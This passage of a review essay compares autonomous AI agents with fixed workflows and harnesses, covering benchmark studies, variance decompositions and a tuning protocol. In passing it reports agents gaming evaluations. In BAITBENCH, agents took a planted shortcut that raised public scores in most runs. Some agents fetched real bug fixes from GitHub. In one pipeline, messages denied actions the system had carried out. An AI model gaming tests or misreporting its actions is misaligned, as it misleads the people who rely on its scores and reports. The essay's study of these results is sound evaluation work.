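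In ChatEval, one of the fixed workflows, the copies discuss an answer before submitting it. Fu and colleagues compared the first and final answers to 371 school mathematics problems from one run. During discussion, the copies changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones. But on a benchmark of following detailed instructions, the same workflow scored 85.3 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent for the single loop. Rereading may be more useful for catching a missed instruction than for checking a sum that was already right.

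Fu and colleagues kept the model, tools and scoring the same but let each workflow make as many calls as its design required. ChatEval, one of the workflows, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent's loop. The workflows also ran that loop inside their own steps. The results are therefore evidence about adding structure around an agent, and weaker evidence about what happens when code makes decisions that a model would otherwise make.

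### When information must be discovered

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from a collection of documents and giving them to the model along with the question. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed RAG pipeline with an agent whose only tool was search, so that the agent had no abilities the pipeline lacked. The documents covered finance, English grammar, general knowledge and factual claims to check against Wikipedia. They tested each stage of the task separately, so the results show which decisions the model made well.

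The first decision is whether a question needs a search. The pipeline used a router, which compares each question with labelled examples, while the agent decided for itself. The researchers scored both with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, which penalises both missed and needless searches. The agent did slightly better on finance (98.8 against 95.7) and grammar (99.8 against 96.6), but much worse on factual claims (64.6 against 87.9). Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low score on factual claims to needless searches, but their figures suggest that missed searches were the problem, as the agent searched for only 49.3 per cent of the claims that called for it. A claim about a general fact doesn't look like a question for a special collection, and the router had examples to guide it.

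The next decision is how to phrase the search. The pipeline always had the model write a paragraph answering the question, then searched with that paragraph instead, because it resembles the documents more than a short question does. The agent chose whether and how to rewrite the question. Search quality was measured by NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The agent averaged 55.6, the pipeline 52.8 and a plain search 50.3. Most of the agent's lead over the pipeline came from the general-knowledge questions, which were the most varied, and the two were level on the finance questions.

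The agent did worst at refining the results, scoring 43.9, against 49.5 for the pipeline and 45.5 for a plain search. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because the pipeline had a separate model trained to re-rank documents, while the agent could only search again. The agent did so in only 10 per cent of cases, and about half of the documents it then found were the same as before. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving agents a re-ranking step too. Overall, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long.

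An agent can also do better than a model that starts with all the material. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) tested small open models on questions about system administration. One configuration put the full context into the prompt, and another let a planning agent gather what it needed with tools. With Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, the agent raised the share of correct answers from 0.43 to 0.88. Asking the models to reason explicitly over the full context produced no comparable gain, and it lowered Qwen 3.5's score from 0.72 to 0.49. More reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain the agent's lead. The agent may have done better because it selected less text to read, and a workflow that filters the context well might get the same benefit.

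Fu and colleagues ran their seven systems on GAIA, a set of assistant questions that usually take some browsing or file reading. The best was Jarvis, even though such questions ought to favour a free agent. Jarvis always goes through the same four stages of planning the tasks, assigning them, carrying them out and writing the answer. It solved 46.7 per cent of the 165 questions, against 37.6 for the single loop, and used fewer tokens. The lead is 15 questions in a single run, so the result needs repeating. But it fits the design of Jarvis. The code sets only the order of work, which can be done without knowing what the work will turn up, and the model decides the content of the plan and the searches.

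"Autonomy" sometimes means how much a prompt leaves unspecified. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) wrote two prompts for each of 12 office tasks, such as checking a client database against a trust deed. The high-autonomy prompt mostly described the desired result, while the low-autonomy prompt also specified the files to use, the steps to follow, the output format and where to save the output. GPT-4o, running in OpenHands, passed 49.0 per cent of 49 checkpoints with the high-autonomy prompts and 69.4 per cent with the low-autonomy prompts. It completed two tasks with the high-autonomy prompts and four with the low-autonomy prompts, which also had a slightly lower average cost.

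Milsom's 20-point gain mostly measures the value of information, not of workflows, because the model chose its own actions in a loop in both arms. On a task that involved adding up a client's assets, for instance, the agent failed to open the source files under the short prompt and passed one of five checkpoints. With the file paths in the prompt, it passed all five. On tasks that depended on sending messages or arranging meetings, the extra detail did not change the number of checkpoints passed. The task itself also sometimes differed between the two prompts, since the longer prompt for the trust deed asked for an additional column in the output.

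### When errors need repair

Some of the largest gains for agents are in repairing broken research code. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* built 130 test cases by planting errors in the R code of five published papers. A repair counted only if the code ran and produced the original results.

The prompt-based arm in this study was a fixed loop, not a single call. Code ran the broken script, put the error log into a prompt, asked the model for a corrected script and tried again, up to five times. The two agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, also received error messages and could retry, but they could open files and run any commands as well, for up to 20 minutes. All three used Qwen3-Coder, and the table shows the percentage of cases each repaired.

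| Planted errors | Fixed loop | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as wrong file paths or missing packages | 52.9 | 81.5 | 96.3 |
| Intermediate, such as missing variables | 55.3 | 76.9 | 91.7 |
| Structural, such as missing parts of the analysis | 54.2 | 69.2 | 82.1 |

The agents' advantage was largest on the simplest failures, where they led by 29 and 43 points, compared with 15 and 28 on structural errors. The researchers nevertheless conclude that agents are particularly strong on complex failures. A system that can list the files in a folder can easily correct a wrong file path, but the fixed loop had no step for listing files. Some of the agents' lead therefore probably comes from this ability, which a programmer could add to the loop with a line of code.

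The study does not control for the agents' own instructions and tools, or for the stopping rules, since a 20-minute limit is not equivalent to five rounds. The two agents also differed by 13 to 15 points with the same model, so a good part of Claude Code's lead over the fixed loop comes from something other than being an agent. The agents' containers also held the correct outputs, but the researchers read the logs and found that no agent had opened them before finishing its repair.

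Gray, Yotam and Udrea (2025), in *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation*, isolated the repair stage more carefully. Their pipeline translates signal-processing functions from MATLAB, a language for numerical work, into the languages engineers use to describe computer chips. Models have seen little chip-description code and make many syntax errors in it. The study compared a repair routine that followed a fixed sequence designed by experts with an agent that chose its own tools. Across 42 functions and three model sizes, the agent repaired more errors. With mid-sized models, the share of translations that reached simulation rose by over 20 percentage points. Since the rest of the pipeline stayed the same, this is better evidence that choosing the next repair step is useful when errors are hard to predict. However, the sample was small, and the study tested only one of many possible fixed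 sequences.

A workflow can prevent a model from correcting its own mistake, as happened in Huyut's bank. The pipeline required the model to list its actions before writing the message to the customer. In several cases, the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but the forbidden withdrawal was already on the list and went through. In 41.3 per cent of the pipeline's violations, the message denied the action that the system had carried out, compared with 26.1 per cent across all five harnesses. Two language models made these judgements, and Huyut checked a sample by hand. Having the model write the message before listing the actions might prevent some of these errors without giving it more autonomy.

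### How firmly the evidence supports a pattern by task

The comparisons fit a modest version of the common expectation. A workflow can match an agent when code can collect the relevant facts beforehand, as in the bank experiment, and an agent has an advantage when the environment contains something the programmer didn't plan for. The evidence for the agent's advantage comes from weaker study designs. The bank experiment held most things constant and found a gap of under two points, while the study of research code compared a simple loop with finished products and found gaps of up to 43 points. The two studies differed in both the task and the quality of the competing systems, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the gaps is due to the task.

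Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem. In the best example, from Ferrazzi and colleagues, the same agent was better than the pipeline at phrasing searches but worse at recognising when a factual claim needed a search. A label like "information must be discovered" is therefore coarse, because it covers both decisions. Bug fixing is even harder to classify, because its broad stages are known but its details have to be found and its patches often fail the first time.

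The base model can matter as much as the task. Gray and colleagues conclude that agents compensate most for the limits of small and mid-sized models. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, however, the planning agent helped the larger and newer models but cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.34 to 0.11. A small model may need the extra chances to correct itself that an agent loop provides, but be unable to run the loop. Several results that favour bounded configurations come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models handle long loops much better, so these results are weak evidence about how the same comparisons would turn out today.

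## How much can the harness alone change a model's score?

In the study of broken research code, OpenCode and Claude Code ran the same model, yet their repair rates differed by 13 to 15 points. Both are autonomous agents, so the difference must come from something other than autonomy, such as the prompts, the tools or the way each harness trims a long context. A workflow's score also depends on details like these, so the gap between one agent and one workflow combines the effect of autonomy with the effects of other differences between the two harnesses.

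The chance choice of harness can produce a large gap between an agent and a workflow. Suppose autonomy makes no difference, and one model's scores have a standard deviation of 7 points across agent harnesses and 7 points across workflows. The difference between one agent and one workflow then has a standard deviation of √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points, so an experimenter would see a gap of 10 points or more about three times in ten. Averaging four harnesses of each kind would halve that standard deviation to about 5 points. A gap between one agent and one workflow is therefore evidence that autonomy matters only if it is large compared with the spread among harnesses of the same kind.

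### Three agent loops on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured this spread on GAIA's assistant questions. The study was preregistered, meaning that Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It compared three loops:

- **ReAct** is the standard single-agent loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it answers.
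- **Planner-actor-rater** gives the model three roles. The planner proposes the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a full plan without tools. A fresh prompt then receives the plan and carries it out.

The two planning loops are slightly more bounded than ReAct because their code makes planning the first step, but the model chooses the tool calls in all three loops. Five models attempted 139 questions three times in each loop, and 5,907 of the 6,255 runs finished without a software error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder (Level 2) questions. The main figures count failed runs as wrong, and those in brackets leave out runs lost to one software defect.

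| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap between planning loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) | 20.2 (26.2) | 20.2 (26.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) | 9.7 (22.1) | 2.3 (3.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) | 14.0 (27.9) | 4.3 (1.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
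| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus, shrinks to 14 if runs lost to a software defect count as wrong. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software could not read, which ended 314 runs, all by Claude models in the planning loops. ReAct used a different web tool and lost no runs. Counting the lost runs as wrong penalises the planning loops for a fault in the client, but leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful, because the error appeared after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context. This happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions. The true gap is therefore likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

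Under the preregistered plan, every loop would have the same tools, but ReAct kept the tools of a ready-made implementation, which had a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in both the loop and the tools. Starace regards the comparison between the two planning loops, which had identical tools, as the clean one. For Opus, those two loops differ by only 1 to 4 points.

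This matters because Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the loop, and the study's most striking conclusion was that the prediction failed. On the easier Level 1 questions, the Claude models fitted the prediction once the lost runs were left out, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace rejected it because the Level 2 gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and a regression found that Opus gained more from the planning loops than most of the other models did. But the large Level 2 gaps for Sonnet and Opus both involve ReAct. Between the planning loops, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which roughly fits the prediction, although Gemini's 11 points don't. The study is good evidence that whole harnesses can differ by more than 10 points on a strong model, but much weaker evidence that the design of the loop was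 responsible.

The other predictions had mixed results. At least one model showed the predicted 10-point gap on Level 1. Planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 only for the Claude models, and planning first did not help on questions with attached documents. Starace also departed from the plan by running every model with its reasoning mode off, mainly to control costs. A loop that makes the model write a plan may replace some of the missing reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on.

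### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim in their paper on disclosing the harness. Their Binding Constraint Thesis holds that on long tasks, among frontier models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. Their argument comes from control theory. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness builds the context, so it also determines whether the model finds out about a mistake in time to fix it.

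To make the claim testable, they define two variances of the benchmark score B(M, H):

HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)], MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)].

HV is how much one model's score varies across harnesses, and MV is how much scores vary across models in one harness. Over a full grid of models and harnesses, the total variance splits into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction.

The first part measures how much scores differ between models after averaging over harnesses, and the second measures how much they differ between harnesses after averaging over models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. If an experiment on long tasks with comparable models found a larger average MV than average HV, that would count against the thesis.

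Much of the published evidence on how the harness affects scores comes from leaderboards. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran several models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a subset of 50 bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68 per cent of the bugs in SWE-Agent and 34 per cent in the leaderboard's own Generalist agent. GPT-5 dropped from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 points. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved to Claude Code, about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in one standard harness.

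These gaps are large, but it is hard to tell what caused them. SWE-Agent has an interface built for editing code repositories, while the Generalist is a multi-purpose agent that the leaderboard also uses for airline customer service. The 34-point gap may therefore come from SWE-Agent's specialised tools. Bugs could also explain some of it, since the leaderboard's researchers warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. The leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* gives a range of scores only for agents that were run more than once.

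The SWE-bench Pro figures come from a page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. A later version of the page, *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), reports, from a footnote, that the top three entries on the "standardized" public board ran in mini-SWE-agent, so even that board may mix harnesses. Selection is another problem, because companies have more reason to publish a harness change that raised a score than one that had no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational and that the teams building the harnesses had different engineering budgets.

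They therefore ran their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried failed calls. The full harness also made the model check its work at each step, monitored for repeated actions and could roll the work back to a checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over two runs.

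| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The average HV is 7.8 times the average MV. In the decomposition of these nine scores, the harness accounts for about 88 per cent of the variance, the model for 3 per cent and the interaction between them for 9 per cent.

The choice of models and harnesses made a result like this very likely. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard, then built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Models of unequal strength in three similar harnesses would probably have reversed the ratio. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, on which twelve models in one harness were spread over 16.8 points and five harnesses with one model over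 only 4.9. The thesis is limited to comparable models, which keeps MV small by definition, but it doesn't limit the harnesses in the same way. The ratio therefore depends on which models and harnesses were tested, and it is weak evidence about models and harnesses in general.

Two other details weaken the experiment. The models' ranking changed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those changes depend on a lead of half a point, or one bug in 200 attempts. Also, even the best score, 65.5 per cent, is well below the 77.4 per cent that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached on the full benchmark in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Limits such as 50 steps per bug and 4,096 tokens per reply may have lowered all three models' scores.

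Still, each model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, and repeated runs differed by no more than a point. Judging from the logs, the improved harness seems to have reduced badly formed commands and lost context, and the full harness seems to have caught patches that fixed one test but broke others. The full harness, which produced the highest scores here, was also the most bounded of the three, because its code could reject an empty patch or undo the model's work.

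### Finished coding agents differ less

Developers usually choose between finished harnesses, and the score gaps between those tend to be smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses with nearly the same system prompts. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 per cent of the tasks in Goose and 50 per cent in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 per cent in Goose and 46 per cent in the other two. Only the 8-point gap was close to statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks for some combinations of model and harness, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

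Harnesses with similar total scores can behave differently. On the eight tasks that required a new program, OpenHands succeeded in 69 per cent of attempts and the other two harnesses in 38 per cent, though with only 16 attempts per harness. When Goose failed, it usually stopped without a solution, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one or ran out of turns.

Vats and Golev emphasize token use more than pass rates. They report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, though the true ratio is probably much smaller. Goose's totals work out to roughly 500 to 750 tokens per turn, too few to cover even the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness normally sends with every call. Its counter may have missed most of the repeated input, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

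Liu and Han ran a larger study with seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see whether switching harnesses altered the results more than rerunning did. Their agents had no internet access because in early runs 71 per cent of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub.

On the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome for 13 per cent of the bugs, the same share as rerunning the same setup. Changing the model changed the outcome for 26 per cent. Four of the models also attempted 445 other bugs, which allowed twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses. In eight of these, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. The most expensive harness cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

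There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's fix rate on the 445 bugs was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest bugs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the others. A developer who tested only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

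Changing the harness may also affect how a model behaves without affecting how often it succeeds. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. The agents took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs. Three of the seven models ran in their developers' harnesses and the other four in OpenCode, so the researchers reran two of the three in OpenCode to see whether the harness explained the differences between models. The cheating rate rose from 50.9 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1 to 67.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with about 100 matched runs per model, the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not measure how much the harness changes task success.

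### Why the gaps range from zero to 55 points

The studies probably disagree because some compare harnesses of similar quality and others do not. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all coding agents that can read and edit files and run tests. The largest gaps appear when one harness lacks something the task needs, as the Generalist probably did on SWE-bench, or when it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

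The harness's effect also depends on the strength of the model. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for small models that run on a laptop. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this harness scored 0.82 out of 1, while the best of three existing harnesses scored 0.27. The model stopped within two minutes in 53 of its 54 runs with the existing harnesses, although it had at least ninety minutes. Mingbird runs its own checks on the files and does not accept a task as finished if they fail. Large models usually run such checks unprompted. The developers were comparing their own specialised product with general ones, which may have widened the 0.55 gap, but the runs that stopped early suggest that much of it is real.

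Small gaps can also be misleading, because a nearly solved benchmark leaves little room for a harness to help. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, so another harness could add at most 3 points. On harder tasks, the harness may still matter for strong models. *How good is your harness?* (2026), an analysis of scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model.

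Tight token limits can turn differences in token use into differences in score. A harness that uses three times as many tokens as another may do equally well when tokens are unlimited but fail when they run out. Liu and Han mention a study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the context could hold only 20,000 tokens.

How large a gap must be before it can be attributed to autonomy therefore depends on the harnesses an experimenter could reasonably have used. For a strong model fixing ordinary bugs in mature harnesses, a gap of more than about 5 points from the harness alone would be unusual. With a small model, home-made loops or unequal tools, even 20 points may have nothing to do with autonomy. CodeAct's 13-point lead over Agentless with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeds the lower threshold but not the higher one. Running a second agent and a second workflow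 would have shown which threshold applied. If the two agents had differed by 13 points, the lead would have been weak evidence that autonomy helped.

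## How can engineering and prompt-tuning effort be equalized?

Running a second agent and a second workflow helps only if the experimenter puts similar work into agents and workflows. Jiang and colleagues gained 21 points just by reworking the Agentless workflow for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they did no such work on the rival agent. That gain is larger than most of the published gaps between workflows and agents.

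### How a tuned arm beats a default one

Researchers can unintentionally bias a comparison. A team that has built a new agent reads its failed runs every day and fixes problems such as a confusing tool description or an instruction that makes the model stop too early. The same team often runs the rival system only once, with its default settings.

Write S(c, e) for the score that configuration c reaches after tuning effort e, with the model, tasks and scorer fixed. If the team spends e₁ on its own configuration c₁ and e₀ on the rival c₀, the measured gap has two parts:

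S(c₁, e₁) − S(c₀, e₀) = [S(c₁, e₁) − S(c₁, e₀)] + [S(c₁, e₀) − S(c₀, e₀)].

The first bracket is what the extra tuning added to c₁, and the second is the gap at equal effort. If the baseline is left at its default settings, e₀ is zero and the first bracket contains the whole benefit of tuning c₁. The total can then favour c₁ even if c₁ is the weaker design.

*HarnessBridge* (2026), a typical case, describes a trainable controller for agent harnesses and compares it with existing harnesses such as OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. The model, tasks and time limits were the same for all, but the existing harnesses ran in their official configurations, with no tuning for the benchmark. This is a fair test for a developer who would otherwise use one of those harnesses unmodified. It can't show that the trainable controller is a better design, because the existing harnesses were not comparably tuned.

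An extra arm can show how much of a gain comes from tuning. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve twenty published machine-learning models. The original researchers had already tuned ten of them, so neglected settings are unlikely to explain all the gains. The study also included a tuning-only arm, in which the same agent (Claude Opus 4.6) had the same 12 hours on eight processors and could search over numerical settings but not change the model's structure. This arm did worse than the unrestricted agent on every benchmark, and on Mars-Bench it achieved less than a tenth of the gain. A comparison of configurations could include a similar arm, in which the experimenter may reword prompts and adjust settings but not change who decides the steps.

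### Equal effort and equal quality

*Equal effort* means that each arm gets the same amount of tuning, measured in working hours, rounds of revision or calls to an automatic optimizer. *Equal quality* means that the experimenter tunes each arm until further tuning stops helping, however long that takes. In symbols, the two gaps are

equal effort: S(c₁, e) − S(c₀, e),

equal quality: S(c₁, e₁\*) − S(c₀, e₀\*),

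where e\* is the effort at which an arm's score stops rising. The two can disagree about which arm is better, as in this invented example, which gives the percentage of bugs fixed after different amounts of tuning.

| Rounds of tuning (invented figures) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 52 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Fixed workflow | 40 | 50 | 58 | 64 | 67 | 67 |

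The agent works fairly well from the start but soon stops improving. The workflow starts badly because its programmer has to find out which steps are needed to fix the bugs, but it eventually scores higher. After ten rounds of tuning each, the agent leads by 4 points. When both are tuned equally well, the workflow leads by 5 points, having had four times as much tuning.

Unequal effort could make either of the same two systems look better. A team that tuned only the agent, for ten rounds, would report a 22-point win for the agent, while a team that tuned only the workflow, for 40 rounds, would report a 15-point win for the workflow.

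Equal effort is the fair rule for a team with two weeks to build something. If the team has time for only ten rounds of tuning, it should choose the agent. Equal quality is a better rule for estimating how much a limit on autonomy lowers performance in the long run, since a company that must keep its systems bounded for years also has years to improve them. Readers can answer both questions if they have a curve of score against effort for each arm, but a single pair of scores is enough for at most one.

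Whether effort is equal also depends on the unit used to measure it. If one trial of a single call costs a cent and one trial of an agent costs a dollar, a tuning budget of 100 dollars buys 10,000 trials of the single call but only 100 of the agent. Giving both the same number of trials means spending a hundred times as much money on the agent. Running each arm after tuning needs a separate budget. Measuring effort in hours of human work introduces a different bias, because an engineer who has built ten agents and no workflows will achieve more in an hour spent on the agent. Finished products also benefit from work done before the experiment. In a comparison of Claude Code with a simple repair loop on broken research code, the loop was new, while Claude Code already had a long history of development.

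### A tuning protocol

Suppose a team has 300 bugs and wants to compare a fixed workflow with an autonomous agent. The team could proceed as follows, adjusting the numbers to its budget.

1. Write down what each arm may become. Code must set the order of steps in the workflow, and the model must set it in the agent. Prompts, tool descriptions and error handling are open to change in both.
2. Split the bugs at random into 60 for tuning, 40 for choosing among the tuned versions and 200 for the final test. Both arms use the same split, and nobody looks at the test bugs.
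3. Make sure that each arm runs properly before tuning starts. A workflow that can't parse the model's output, as Agentless at first could not with Gemini, isn't yet ready for comparison.
4. Give each arm the same tuning budget, such as 40 proposed revisions. Use the same automatic optimizer with the same settings for both. An optimizer is usually another language model that reads failed runs, edits the prompts or code and tries again.
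5. Repeat the whole search at least three times per arm, because one lucky revision can decide a search.
6. After 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 revisions, pick the version that does best on the 40 selection bugs. Freeze its prompts, code and settings.
7. Run the frozen versions on the test bugs and draw the two curves. If one is still rising at the end, the study has measured equal effort and not equal quality.
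8. Publish a log of the effort, with the hours worked, the revisions tried, the optimizer's cost and any repairs by hand.

The separate test set is necessary because choosing the best of many versions also selects for luck. Suppose each of 20 revisions would fix 60 per cent of bugs in the long run. On 40 bugs, each score has a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score close to 75 per cent on average, by chance alone. An arm with more revisions has more chances to get a high score, so its best score on the selection bugs can rise even if the tuning achieves nothing.

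*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches much like this one. Each began from the same program and made 80 proposals, with three repeats per setting and separate tasks for the search and the final test. Most of the improvement came early, which is a reason to save versions more often at the start. On two benchmarks, scores on a random part of the search set guided the optimizer about as well as scores on the full set, while a search with no scores did much worse.

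Choosing between two similar versions takes more care. If versions a and b each attempt k tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(σₐ² + σ_b² − 2σₐb) / k

when they attempt the same tasks, where σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances of their scores across tasks and σₐb is the covariance. Related versions tend to fail on the same tasks, so the covariance is positive and using the same tasks reduces the noise. If they attempt different tasks, the covariance term disappears. In replays by Luo and colleagues with 60 of 300 tasks, though, sharing random tasks raised the share of close pairs in the right order only from 62.6 to 64.9 per cent. Sharing tasks that had separated earlier versions raised it to 73.2 per cent. Tasks that every version solves, or none does, are little help in choosing.

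### One optimizer, two arms

Giving both arms the same optimizer does not guarantee that both benefit. *MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) applied one optimizer to two systems that answer difficult research questions by searching the web. The single-agent system used one copy of Gemini 3 Flash, while in the multi-agent system one copy split up the question and sent the parts to other copies. The optimizer, a coding agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had ten training questions and ten rounds of revision for each system. *MULTILOOP* then tested both systems on 890 other questions.

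Before tuning, the single agent answered 68.7 per cent of questions correctly and the multi-agent system 67.3 per cent, each with a margin of error of about two points. Tuning lowered the single agent's score to 65.5 per cent and raised the multi-agent system's to 71.9 per cent, turning a near tie into a 6.4-point lead for the multi-agent system. But a developer who noticed that tuning had harmed the single agent would go back to its original version. When the better version of each system is used, the lead is 3.2 points, only slightly more than chance could explain given the reported margins of error.

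The single agent got worse because a revision cut off its tools' output at 30,000 characters. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might have prevented this. The choice of questions probably also mattered, because they picked ten that every untuned system had failed. Scores on those questions could only improve, so the optimizer could not detect damage to questions the agent could already answer. A tuning set should therefore include some tasks that each arm already solves.

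The multi-agent system's best score came from a tool for downloading files and stricter instructions about the form of the answer. Neither requires several agents, so adding both to the single agent would show how much of the lead comes from using several agents. After tuning, the subordinate agents also made 236 tool calls per question, up from 141, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. When they let the optimizer edit only prompts, the multi-agent system fell to 64.6 per cent, below the untuned single agent. Both systems were autonomous, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of autonomy, but it shows that the rules for tuning can determine which configuration scores higher.

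### Why the same optimizer isn't neutral

An arm that starts with a low score has more room to improve. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) tested an optimizer on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with up to 15 rounds of revision. Scores rose in 14 of them, and the average gain was 14.5 points. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. On a customer-service benchmark where scores were already near the maximum, gains were as small as 1.1 points. Unequal tuning can therefore distort a comparison far more with a weak model than with a strong one.

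Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*. They tuned harnesses for three small models on seven office tasks and saw significant improvement in 16 of the 21 combinations. The more capable small models gained 48.8 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the less capable ones. Both studies' findings could be true if models of middling capability benefit most, because very weak models can't follow a better harness and very strong ones have little left to gain. Neither study tests this directly.

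The benefit of tuning also depends on how varied the tasks are. Yang and colleagues found that tuning worked best when the tasks followed a stable routine, and accuracy differed by 21.1 per cent between the least and most diverse settings. In *HarnessX*, a single harness stopped improving on GAIA's varied questions. Improvement resumed when the optimizer could keep separate versions for different questions, and scores rose by 13.6 points over 15 rounds. An untuned workflow is therefore an especially poor baseline for routine work, because tuning can build much of the routine into it.

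An optimizer can also make one arm more like the other. On one of the office tasks, reviewing budget requests, tuning raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma 4 26B from 75.0 to 98.3 per cent. The tuned harness limited the model's autonomy by giving it a fixed plan and fewer tools, and by blocking it from sending the same message twice. If an experimenter let the optimizer make such changes in the "autonomous" arm, the score would no longer measure full autonomy, so the protocol begins by stating which changes are allowed in each arm. The frontier model in the same example scored 97.3 per cent with the generic harness, so the comparison was again between a tuned system and an untuned one.

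Some biases come from how optimizers work. An optimizer that edits code can change an agent's tools, memory and loop as well as its prompt, whereas a single call has only a prompt to edit. But an agent's long record of steps is harder to read than the output of a workflow's stages, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that the records of many agents can overwhelm an optimizer's context. They also found that their optimizer mostly reworded prompts and left the structure alone, which would do little for a workflow with its steps in the wrong order. Running a second optimizer of a different kind, or asking an engineer who favours the losing arm to improve it, would test whether the ranking depends on the tuning method.

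### Fairness rules in two papers

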